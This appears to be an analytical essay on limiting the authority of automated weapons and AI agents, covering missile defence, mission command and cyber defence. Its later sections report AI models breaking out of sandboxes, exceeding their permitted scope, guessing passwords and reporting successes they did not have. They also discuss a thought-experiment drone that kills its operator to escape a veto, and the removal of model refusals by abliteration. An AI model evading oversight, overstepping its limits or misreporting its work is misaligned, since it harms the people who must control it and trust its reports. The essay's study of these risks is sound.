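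People who favour autonomous weapons sometimes point to Aegis as proof that militaries already have them. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre answers that a supervised defence which the crew can turn off is very different from a machine that hunts for targets on its own. He says the two would be alike only if the crew put Aegis in its most automatic mode, pointed the ship at enemy territory and got off.

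### Rockets that Iron Dome ignores

Israel's Iron Dome follows a different kind of rule and lets a rocket fall if it is heading for open ground. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, the system does this to save interceptors, and one battery can defend up to 150 square kilometres.

Firing only at rockets headed for populated areas saves Iron Dome many interceptors. During a few days of fighting in May 2023, 975 rockets from Gaza reached Israel. The batteries intercepted 380, which the Israeli military called 97 per cent of those heading for populated areas, according to The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*. About a dozen got through, and 583 fell in fields or the sea. Firing at every rocket would have taken about two and a half times as many interceptors.

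The rule depends on the computer calculating where rockets will land, which it can do because unguided rockets follow predictable paths. The rule also depends on an up-to-date map of populated areas. Someone has to check that both conditions hold. If an army camps in an empty field, someone has to redraw the map.

### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would remove some of this predictability. Some of its proposed interceptors would orbit the Earth and hit long-range missiles while their engines were still burning. This phase lasts three to five minutes, according to IDGA's *Space-Based Interceptors*. If satellites took 45 seconds to confirm a launch and an interceptor took 100 seconds to arrive, operators would have between 35 seconds and about two and a half minutes to decide.

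A missile's landing point keeps changing until its engines stop, so Iron Dome's rule would not work. A rocket carrying a satellite can also look much like a missile at first. Operators could exclude announced launches, but an enemy might then announce a satellite launch to cover an attack.

The number of shots also creates pressure to automate. IDGA cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a layer able to stop ten nearly simultaneous missiles would need 7,800 satellites. With two interceptors for each missile, only 20 satellites would fire, and software would have to pick them. Like the swarm's pairing of drones and vehicles, that choice is fast and mostly harmless. Deciding whether a launch is an attack is a separate task, and an error there would be far more dangerous.

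General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, wants operators to have a dial that sets the level of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to turn it up as a fight speeds up (quoted in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*, 2026). In peacetime, he says, people could approve everything. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what moves the dial. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them.

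All this is still a plan. Twelve companies are competing to build the orbiting interceptors, and they had passed the first of four stages by August, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). The Space Force does not expect to attempt an interception before June 2029, and Guetlein has not committed to buying any of the interceptors.

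### What narrow limits cost in combat

Commanders have several ways to keep a fast weapon's authority narrow, and each one gives the enemy something.

The simplest rule limits the weapon to a zone. Suppose Aegis may launch only at objects within 10 kilometres. In the earlier example, an interceptor would then meet the 1,000-metre-a-second missile about 4.4 kilometres from the ship. If Aegis could launch as soon as it confirmed the contact, they would meet 8.7 kilometres out. The limit protects aircraft beyond 10 kilometres, but it roughly halves the distance between the ship and the explosion.

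Restricting the class of target works well for missiles but badly for drones. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a serving officer says a Houthi missile is easy to recognise from its speed and starting point, whereas "all these drones just act like airplanes". A rule that covers only missiles leaves people to sort drones from friendly aircraft just when they are busiest. A former destroyer captain said this was hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen aircraft as well as missiles and drones. This kind of confusion has caused deaths on land. In January 2024, a drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

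Time limits fail when the attack comes without warning. The Carney fought 51 engagements in six months. Even if each had lasted an hour, the ship would have needed its automatic modes for only about 1 per cent of the deployment, but the crew could not have known in advance which hours those would be. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx was on standby. Iraq was not at war with the United States, so the captain had little reason to expect an attack.

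A veto window delays the shot, and the harm from that delay depends on the missile's speed. Against the slower missile in the table, a crew could take 20 seconds to object and still have time for a second shot. Against the faster one, a 10-second window would use up most of the 13 seconds available. The crew can recover some time by launching first and deciding while the interceptor is in the air. Many of the Navy's Standard missiles home in on a radar beam that the ship reflects off the target, so the crew can abort a shot by switching off the beam. Against the faster missile, this adds up to 11 seconds to decide, but aborting wastes an interceptor that may have cost $2 million. Phalanx fires too late for either method to help much.

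A commander can also let machines act freely when people can undo the effects. In Israel, a radar detection can set off sirens within seconds without anyone's approval, because the civil defence command wrote the rules beforehand and has practised them against thousands of real launches, as Gopalaswamy and Dant describe. People near Gaza may have only 15 seconds to reach shelter, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*, and they lose a few minutes to a false alarm. Ships can similarly launch decoys or jam a missile's radar automatically. But such measures may not stop the missile, and decoys run out.

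Whether an act is reversible also depends on the observer's position. A battery can break a radar lock on an aircraft at any moment, but the pilot has to judge at once whether a missile will follow. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to his aircraft.

### When the enemy learns the rules

Naval mines show clearly how an enemy can beat a fixed rule, because a mine can follow only one. In November 1939 German aircraft began dropping magnetic mines in British estuaries, and the mines sank dozens of ships within weeks. After one landed on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, a Royal Navy team took it apart and found that it exploded when a steel hull disturbed the Earth's magnetic field around it. The British fitted ships with electric cables that cancelled most of this disturbance, and swept the mines with cables that imitated it. German engineers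 responded with mines that let several ships pass before exploding, and later with mines that reacted to sound.

The mines are evidence for both sides. The British found a way around the rule within a few weeks of getting a mine to examine. But the Germans responded with a new trigger and did not need a mine that could choose its own goals.

Modern crews can change their rules much faster. Technicians ashore helped the Carney's crew adapt Aegis during the Red Sea fighting, according to Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*. The Eisenhower group at first relied mostly on ship-launched missiles against drones, but moved to aircraft within months. In early November 2012, Israel tested software that let Iron Dome hit rockets farther away, according to StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Gets Smarter* (2012), and a new campaign began later that month.

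That campaign also exposed a weakness in the rule about open ground. Israeli planners had expected to intercept about a tenth of the rockets fired at small towns. Hamas fired larger and longer-range rockets at cities, which are harder to miss, and about a third of its 1,500 rockets needed an interceptor, as StrategyPage's *Iron Dome Keeps Moving* (2013) recounts. It is unclear whether Hamas was trying to exploit the rule or simply had better rockets. The rule remained sound, and the batteries still stopped about 85 per cent of the rockets heading for populated areas, but they needed about three times as many interceptors as planned for the same number of rockets.

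How easily an enemy can avoid a rule depends on what triggers it. The convoy's guards in the earlier example had a rule triggered by speed, so an attacker could avoid it by sending slower drones. An attacker cannot avoid a rule triggered by approaching the ship, because a weapon has to approach the ship to hit it. The attacker can only disguise its weapons or send more than the defenders can stop. Narrow rules therefore suit the defence of a ship or a base better than an attack, where the target can leave the zone or hide.

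A rule that lets a weapon fire on anything approaching also lets it fire on returning friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing aircrew. The crew can narrow the rule by adding conditions, but each condition gives the enemy something else to imitate.

The statements also cannot be rewritten until the fight is over. If a new weapon arrives that no statement covers, the crew must deal with it by hand in the seconds available, and if the ship sinks, a later rewrite cannot help it. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for the first use of a new weapon in a fast attack. Wider authority would not necessarily help, because a system with more freedom would also be facing the weapon for the first time and would need a suitable weapon of its own to stop it. Giving a Phalanx gun broader goals, for example, would not extend its range beyond 1.5 kilometres.

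### How limits loosen

The other worry is that limits that look firm in peacetime will not survive a war. Britain's naval campaign in the Falklands is a well-documented example, though people made every decision. On 12 April 1982 Britain declared a 200-nautical-mile zone around the islands and threatened to attack Argentine warships inside it. On 30 April it extended the threat to all ships and aircraft supporting the occupation. On 2 May, twenty days after Britain declared the zone, ministers permitted attacks on Argentine warships outside it, and a British submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano, killing 323 people.

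Phalanx's authority has also widened, but its new targets come under closer human control. Navies bought the gun to stop missiles. After suicide bombers in a small boat damaged the destroyer Cole in 2000, the US Navy wanted it to stop boats too. According to Naval Gazing, a website on naval history, an operator controls the improved version when it fires at boats, and it pauses after every 50 rounds so that he can see whether the target is still a threat. Its radar keeps searching for missiles, which the gun can still engage automatically. Boats are slower than missiles and easier to confuse with harmless traffic, so an operator has more time to decide and his judgment is needed more.

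Some of the pressure to automate comes from the other side's defences. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, expects better drone defences to make fully autonomous drones more urgent, because jamming stops drones that need a pilot. In missile defence, a contractor's AI director told Defense One (2025) that he saw people moving from in the loop to on the loop. Both changes could happen without adding new targets.

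Guetlein's dial would make it easy to loosen human control, which is partly its purpose. An operator who turns it up during an alert gains seconds at once, but turning it down brings no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so the dial might stay high long after the attack has ended. If the setting returned to human approval after an hour unless an officer renewed it, the system would be just as fast during the attack. The officer would still have to decide whether a lull meant the attack was over or was a trick.

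## From fixed rules to delegated objectives

A ship's crew can write its firing rules in advance because only a few facts matter. If a rule depends on four yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object is fast, low, closing on the ship and sending no friendly signal, there are 2⁴ = 16 cases, and the crew can think through all of them in port. An agent that runs an airfield's defences overnight also has to deal with weather, damaged aircraft, repair crews, fuel and nearby houses. Twenty yes-or-no questions produce 2²⁰ cases, slightly more than a million. An officer who settled one case a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need nearly six years to cover them all.

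A commander could avoid most of the work of listing triggers and responses by writing rules that cover many cases at once, but then she has to know beforehand which differences between cases don't matter. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* gives a reason to doubt that anyone can. It discusses Tolstoy's view that the causes of events in war are too many and too obscure for people to know, and treats that view as a strong case for mission command. As a permission covers more cases, commanders therefore name a result instead of listing triggers and responses.

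### One order written three ways

Suppose an officer wants an AI agent to protect a military runway against drones overnight. She could write any of these orders:

- Fixed rule: "If an uncrewed aircraft comes within two kilometres of the runway, fire the gun at it."
- Bounded objective: "Keep the runway usable until 06:00, with no closure longer than 20 minutes. You may jam, net or shoot uncrewed aircraft within two kilometres of it, and send out the repair vehicles. Ask the duty officer before you do anything else."
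- Open-ended objective: "Keep the runway usable."

Under the fixed rule, the gun fires at every drone that comes close, including friendly ones, and nobody fills the craters. The bounded objective lets the agent jam a drone instead of shooting when a friendly aircraft is behind it, or repair the runway while the raid continues. Because of the 20-minute allowance, the agent has no reason to take drastic steps to prevent a ten-minute closure.

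With the open-ended objective, the agent might look for the people launching the drones, who may be in a village 15 kilometres away, or cut a town's electricity to shut down their control station. It might also defeat the officer's purpose by refusing to let a transport aircraft with jammed landing gear land, because a crash could block the runway for hours. Any officer knows that runways are there for aircraft to use, but the order doesn't include this. The bounded objective omits it too, but the agent couldn't turn the aircraft away because it would have no authority over air traffic.

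### Mission command for machines

US Army doctrine bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk (Jensen and Kwon, 2025, *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*). The approach returned to favour after 2012, partly because centralised control had failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposed extending all seven principles to autonomous weapons and thought they would keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. Language models have since made it possible to give a machine a mission-type order in ordinary words.

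Jensen, who also co-wrote *Agentic Warfare Is Here*, and Kwon, a major general on the Army staff, expect soldiers to give a swarm an objective, its larger purpose, and their limits and preferences. The software could reply with the probability that the force, in its present condition, can carry out the mission. This depends on the soldier and the algorithm sharing points of reference. Officers acquire theirs by studying the same battles, playing the same wargames and rehearsing missions together. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record such experience as data so that machines can use it too.

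In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Corbett (2025) proposes a more modest plan for drones that lose contact through jamming. Before launch, soldiers would load a list of important enemy systems and the areas where they expect to find them. A drone that lost its link would visit those areas in order and compare its camera footage with the list. If it found a match, it would work out the coordinates and fly back towards its operator until it could transmit them. It would not attack anything. Corbett borrows the term "commander's intent" but uses mainly its most concrete part, the key tasks. If all the areas were empty, the drone would not invent a new task. He recommends "specific, close-ended tasks" as a way to keep people involved in decisions to kill.

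Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), he describes a hobby project in which dozens of agents look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it within his stated intent, even when he is unreachable. He proposes that the Pentagon give half a dozen officers an agentic unit each for a year. Each unit would have a staff of ten, including a lawyer who would settle its authorities and boundaries before missions. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Nichols concedes that his project doesn't translate to combat, since he loses only his own money when his agents fail.

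The three proposals use the same terms but differ in how much they delegate. Corbett's drone could work with instructions only slightly broader than a fixed rule, while Nichols's agents create subordinate agents and issue taskings that no person wrote.

### What human subordinates bring

Mission command works among people partly because commanders can make reasonable assumptions about their subordinates' abilities. The Army's manual, as quoted in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, calls for competent subordinates "in an environment of mutual trust and shared understanding". A colonel who has watched a lieutenant plan a river crossing can safely assume that she can read a map. An AI agent may have been trained on more doctrine than any lieutenant has read, but its skills are less predictable. Nichols points out that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic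 model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols would certify agents one task at a time, which suits a bounded objective much better than an open-ended one, because nobody can list all the tasks an open-ended objective might require.

Copies of one model also fail together. Suppose 100 lieutenants receive an ambiguous order and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. On average one will, and the other 99 can limit the damage. If 100 identical agents all respond the same way, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them misread the order. As Nichols notes, the same uniformity lets engineers fix a flaw in every copy when they find it.

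People can also be held responsible for what they do, and the prospect of a court martial influences a lieutenant before she acts. Nichols accepts that an agent faces no such prospect and argues that responsibility falls on the commander who fielded it. Annett likewise holds that a faster pace of fighting does not lessen human accountability. But a commander can reasonably be held responsible only for results she could have foreseen. She can judge the likely effects of an order that limits an agent to guns and jammers within two kilometres of a runway for one night. If the order has no limits, punishing her for what the agent devised would give people someone to blame, even though she had little control over what it did.

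Soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, and must do so when it is plainly criminal. Many AI models also refuse some requests, but Nichols removes these refusals from his agents by altering the models' internal parameters, a procedure known as abliteration. He does this because a supplier may train a model to refuse to limit its own liability or to comply with a foreign government's rules. He admits that the procedure is imprecise, and retests the models afterwards. For military use, he would train them on the law of war and have officials certify the result. Even so, engineers would be removing a general tendency to refuse and trying to put back a narrower one, and they could not be sure they had succeeded until someone gave a criminal order that their tests had not anticipated.

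### What an order leaves out

Human subordinates also fill in what an order leaves out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an AI system's stated goal to a contract. Economists have long held that real contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, cannot afford to write down all they foresee, and cannot always prove a breach in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but if one stands in her way she walks around it, because she knows what her employer and the law would expect. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

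Leaving something out of an order does more damage when the system pursues its goal harder. Suppose a commander tells an agent to stop enemy lorries from reaching the front tonight. She also cares about civilians but doesn't mention them in the order. The agent can add four measures one after another. She would score each result as the number of lorries stopped minus the harm to civilians, measured on the same scale.

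| What the agent has done | Lorries stopped, out of 100 | Harm to civilians | Value to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked lorries on the open road | 70 | 2 | 68 |
| Also cratered the road | 85 | 5 | 80 |
| Also destroyed a bridge that carries a town's water main | 97 | 40 | 57 |
| Also burned a fuel depot beside a hospital | 99 | 90 | 9 |

An agent that can manage only the first two measures looks well aligned with its commander, but a more capable one goes on to the depot for the sake of two more lorries. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete goal eventually drives the real value as low as it can go. They also found that periodically revising the goal can give better results, which is a reason to make permissions expire even when nothing has visibly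 gone wrong.

The commander could also give the agent a limited target of stopping 80 lorries, but burning the depot would meet that target too. She would have to either tell the agent to start with the least harmful measures and stop when it reaches 80, or forbid attacks on bridges and depots. Forbidding these attacks is simpler because the agent then doesn't need to weigh harm as she would.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

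The best-known story about an incomplete military goal describes an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence missiles, though an operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

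News sites reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied having run one, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence of how any drone behaves. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and the thought experiment illustrates why patching omissions one by one can fail. The trainers protected the operator but not the tower, and protecting the tower would have left some other omission. A drone limited to attacking a list of missile sites could not have attacked the operator or the tower, provided it had no control over that limit.

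Hamilton's imaginary trainers had also given the drone a reason to evade the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, examines how to avoid this by making a machine uncertain about what its user wants. Suppose a drone's software gives a strike a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to the commander and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Striking immediately is worth 2 points on average. Waiting for an officer who always judges correctly is worth 6, because she allows the good strikes and stops the bad ones. If the software instead assumes that every strike is worth 10, as in Hamilton's story, a veto can only lower its score.

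Speed weakens this solution. Waiting gains 4 points in the example, so if the delay loses more than that, even a well-designed drone does better to strike without asking. The gain is smaller still if the officer sometimes judges wrongly.

### Whether current agents stay within limits

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology asks what a capable model will do "when given a difficult goal, some autonomy, and imperfectly enforced constraints". Anthropic has tested this by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 per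 cent for Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. Mythos 5 also exceeded the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal within a year. But if an agent overstepped its limits in 3.1 per cent of missions, it would have an even chance of doing so at least once in 22 missions. Ordinary use produces a much lower rate. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that it worked around safety checks or started other agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses. The monitors may have missed some cases, and a single response covers much less work than a mission.

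A weapon would probably face conditions closer to the sandbox test than to office work, because an enemy tries to make its task impossible. Models sometimes look for holes in a sandbox when they cannot finish the task inside it. Anthropic lists impossible tasks, very long sessions and work involving several agents among the blind spots of its main behavioural tests. A military agent whose enemy has jammed, deceived or outnumbered it could encounter all three in one night.

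Anthropic found out by accident how such a habit can form. A small fraction of Mythos 5.1's training tasks opened on a login screen but supplied no password. The training rewarded completed tasks, so it encouraged the model to guess common passwords or create new access keys. Anthropic then built a test with the same gap, and every production Claude model tried to guess a login in every task. The company also audited its computer-use training environments and found that about half either rewarded such shortcuts or left them open. Staff had checked the environments with older, weaker models that could not find some of the loopholes. An armed force could make the same mistake if it tested its restrictions against this year's agent and then relied on them for next year's.

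Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. In war, an enemy might get past the limits on the runway's agent by sending it a false message that the duty officer had lifted them.

These tests transfer to weapons only in part. Anthropic tested general-purpose models on software tasks, while most weapons run on much simpler programs. Battery life and warhead size limit a drone whatever its orders. Designers can build a boundary into a separate flight controller that the agent cannot alter, much as Aegis crews can disable their missile launchers with a key. The low rates for recent models might also overstate safety, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.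 *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore measure whether a model can tell a test from real use. The same question would arise for weapons, because a firing range looks quite unlike a front line.

### Whether limits lose battles

No public trial seems to have pitted machines with bounded objectives against machines with open-ended ones, so claims about which would win rest on argument. Lacey predicts in Small Wars Journal that forces with human supervisors will lose, but this is an objection to intervening during the fight, not to limits set beforehand. Software can check in far less than a millisecond whether a target lies within two kilometres of a runway, so such a limit hardly slows the machine, though it does rule out some options.

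That loss can be serious. If the runway's agent may act only within two kilometres, the drone crews in the village can keep launching until they run out of drones. The defender's artillery or another unit can still stop them under a separate order, but not if no unit can act in time or if jamming prevents the agent from asking for help.

Suppose the agent has reached such a point and would step outside its limits if it could. If it is right, the defender gains *G*, and if it is wrong, the defender loses *L*. Letting it do so pays only if the probability that it is right exceeds

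L / (G + L)

If saving the runway earns 100 points and a mistaken attack on the village loses 1,000, the agent has to be right more than 91 per cent of the time. If a mistake loses only 100, it has to be right more than half the time. A faster enemy may force this decision more often, but the threshold does not fall unless the defender also stands to lose more by waiting. Wider limits are therefore easiest to justify for jamming and decoys, and hardest for bombs.

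Human armies give some guidance, because even their freest orders have limits. Units receive boundaries, timings and rules of engagement along with the commander's intent. Jensen and Kwon list the "Thunder Run" into Baghdad among the cases officers use to teach mission command. On 7 April 2003 Colonel David Perkins led an armoured brigade into the city centre on what his superiors had planned as a raid. He asked to stay overnight and received permission that day. Part of his initiative was seeing that the order no longer suited the situation and asking for a wider one. He had hours to do this, which the runway's agent might not have.

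Bounded objectives are harder to write. A good bounded version of "Keep the runway usable" must account for friendly flights, the village, lost communications and when the order expires. Much of this work can be reused because runways have similar needs. Staff could also rehearse the order against simulated raids, and the officer can authorise extensions to the limits in advance. For example, if the link fails and two raids have already hit the runway, the agent may jam out to ten kilometres but still may not fire beyond two.

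The tests with impossible tasks suggest that the order should also include an instruction commanders seldom need to give people: "If you cannot keep the runway open within these limits, let it close and report."

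## Cyber defence by AI agents

Cyberattack and cyber defence both run in software, so neither has a delay like a drone's flight to its target, which decision software cannot shorten. Once an intruder is inside a network, the defender's slowest step may be waiting for a person. If competition in speed justifies giving machines wide authority anywhere, it should do so in cyber defence. Attackers and defenders already use AI agents, so this argument can be checked against events as well as forecasts.

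### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its users race to install the patch that repairs it, while attackers race to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Sergej Epp, head of information security at the company Sysdig, built the Zero Day Clock to track the time from disclosure to the first known exploitation. He used 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits from public catalogues, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. The median time was 771 days in 2018 and 84 days in 2021. The Cipher Brief essay on machine-speed decisions uses the clock's mean, which a few very slow exploits pull upwards. The mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. It is projected to reach one minute by 2028.

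Epp counts only publicly disclosed flaws that are known to have been exploited, as Tom's Hardware points out. This leaves out secret exploits, including those of governments, so the best attackers may be faster than the clock suggests. But the method also exaggerates the recent fall in the time to exploitation. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years to enter the data, while a flaw from this October appears only if someone exploited it within two months. Suppose that in every year half of all exploited flaws took a week to be exploited and the other half took two years. Anyone counting six months after disclosure would find only the quick half and report a typical time of one week. This probably helps explain why no recent flaw in the data stayed unexploited for more than six weeks, compared with about 24 per cent the year before. Attackers have very likely sped up, but less steeply than the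 clock shows.

VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025, 15 per cent more than a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports that attackers exploited nearly 30 per cent of them on or before the day the flaw was listed in the standard catalogue. Some of these had already appeared in public advisories. Faster patching would not have helped against the secret ones, because no patch existed. Defenders could only detect the intruder and contain the damage.

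### Attacks that mostly run themselves

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an intrusion campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from reconnaissance to data collection, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025).

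The attackers let the AI agent set the pace and do most of the work, but they kept the decisions with the largest consequences, even though they had little to lose from a mistake on someone else's network. This bears on premise 1. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operators stepping in at a handful of points, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to a break-in or to decide which data to take. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's results because it sometimes reported successes it had not had. The campaign took place a year ago with a weaker model, and a group using today's models would have less need to check.

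AI-driven attacks are now common. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a rise in them since September. Attackers combine automation software that security testers originally wrote for legitimate use with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. This lets them attack more targets, faster and for less money.

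### Isolating, patching and entering

A defender could let an agent isolate a machine, patch a system or enter an adversary's network. People call all three "autonomous cyber defence", but they need very different permissions.

| | Isolating a machine | Patching a system | Entering an adversary's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo needed | Seconds or minutes | Hours | Usually days or more |
| Persistence | Always on, but each isolation can lapse within the hour | Always on, with a person approving each new patch | Weeks or months, perhaps out of contact |
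| Scope | The defender's machines, one action | The defender's software, many possible changes | Other people's machines, many possible actions |
| Reversibility | Reconnect the machine | Usually restore the old version | Often impossible |

Isolation means cutting a machine's connections to the rest of the network. Suppose an intruder doubles the number of machines it controls every ten minutes. An agent that isolates the first machine within a minute limits the loss to that machine, while an analyst who takes an hour loses 64. The agent will also isolate healthy machines. If it misjudges 0.5 per cent of 20,000 harmless events a day, it will wrongly isolate 100 machines. If staff reconnect each one after 15 minutes, the organisation loses 25 machine-hours a day, which most offices would accept to stop a few real intrusions.

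However, an enemy who learns what makes an agent isolate a machine can provoke that response and get a defender to switch off its own radars during a raid. The defender can list machines that the agent may never cut off, and cap how many it may cut off at once, without slowing the agent down. Armies also have to protect the agent itself. An official involved with IRON, a defensive tool planned by the US Army, warned that vulnerable agents roaming a network would give the enemy one more thing to attack, according to DefenseScoop. The Army's requirements for IRON include telling real threats from false alarms and keeping a full record of every action.

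Patching can go wrong in more ways, because other programs may depend on the part that changes. AI tools have begun to write patches as well as find flaws, and the Cipher Brief author thinks that having a person review each patch takes too long. The figures only partly support this. VulnCheck's 884 flaws average about 2.4 a day worldwide, and no organisation runs all the affected software. A small team could approve those patches the same day, but nobody knows beforehand which flaws attackers will choose, so the team has to consider many more. Much of the delay, however, comes from testing a patch and installing it on thousands of machines, which software can do after one human approval.

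Fast cyber defence can also cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. No enemy or AI agent was involved. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the machines and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed. An hour's delay seldom matters when attackers take a day to act, though it might when they are already exploiting the flaw.

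An agent that enters an adversary's network often works on machines that belong to neither side, because attackers often work through computers they have taken over. Disabling such a machine might stop an attack but also shut down its owner, such as a clinic. Disabling the machine is rarely necessary for speed, since the defender can usually block the hostile traffic just as quickly at the edge of its own network. The case for disabling a machine is stronger when it is a server that directs attacks on thousands of victims who cannot block them, but officials normally have days to plan how to take such a server down.

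An intrusion can have narrow limits even when it is out of contact with its makers. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and that researchers discovered in 2010, reached about 100,000 computers. It did physical damage only where it found the enrichment plant's particular equipment, and its makers set it to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. Losing contact therefore did not force them to give it an open-ended goal, but they did need long preparation and a target that changed slowly. If the plant had replaced its equipment every month, the same rules would have failed, which is consistent with premise 4.

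### What the US Army is building

In April 2026 the US Army gathered 14 technology companies for a tabletop exercise about an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that participants discussed using AI agents against continuous cyberattacks. In the scenario, the enemy launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. One result was Project Griffin, in which agents that detect intrusions would also respond to them, with or perhaps without a human operator.

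Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, has suggested that how much freedom AI agents have should depend on circumstances. In Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*, he treats human oversight as the likely default in peacetime but accepts that a wartime wave of attacks may call for a different threshold. This resembles the adjustable automation planned for Golden Dome. Adjusting the level of freedom makes good sense for isolating machines, because delay does more harm during a wave of attacks. It makes much less sense for entering foreign networks, because a wave of attacks does not make it easier to tell who owns the machine at the other end.

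Current practice is stricter. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, says that "humans are all responsible for risk". In October he said that all agent work still had a human in the loop, and that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) also quotes his estimate that an agent did in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. People still check the agents daily.

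The command has a different plan for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, describes a programme code-named ECHOTRIBBLE. The command wants AI agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and find and neutralise targets. Officials told contractors in writing that the programme was "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and that neutralising a target might mean disabling it, temporarily or completely, or deleting it. The agents would move between devices, report back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished.

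The wording on human approval is brief. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, also found this requirement on a public web page. Biddle reported that soldiers could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but that the Army also wanted "Self-Directed Behavior". These phrases could describe very different weapons. With one approval at launch, a fixed list of targets and an expiry date, ECHOTRIBBLE would be a more flexible Stuxnet. If the agents may choose their own targets, it would be close to the cyber agent in the earlier table.

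Even a fixed target list would not settle which machines the agents may use to reach their targets. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, told The Intercept, "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of a US water utility that the enemy had taken over and was using as a base. An agent might knock out the utility on its way to the enemy. An order would therefore need to limit where agents may go as well as what they may attack. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing accidental damage.

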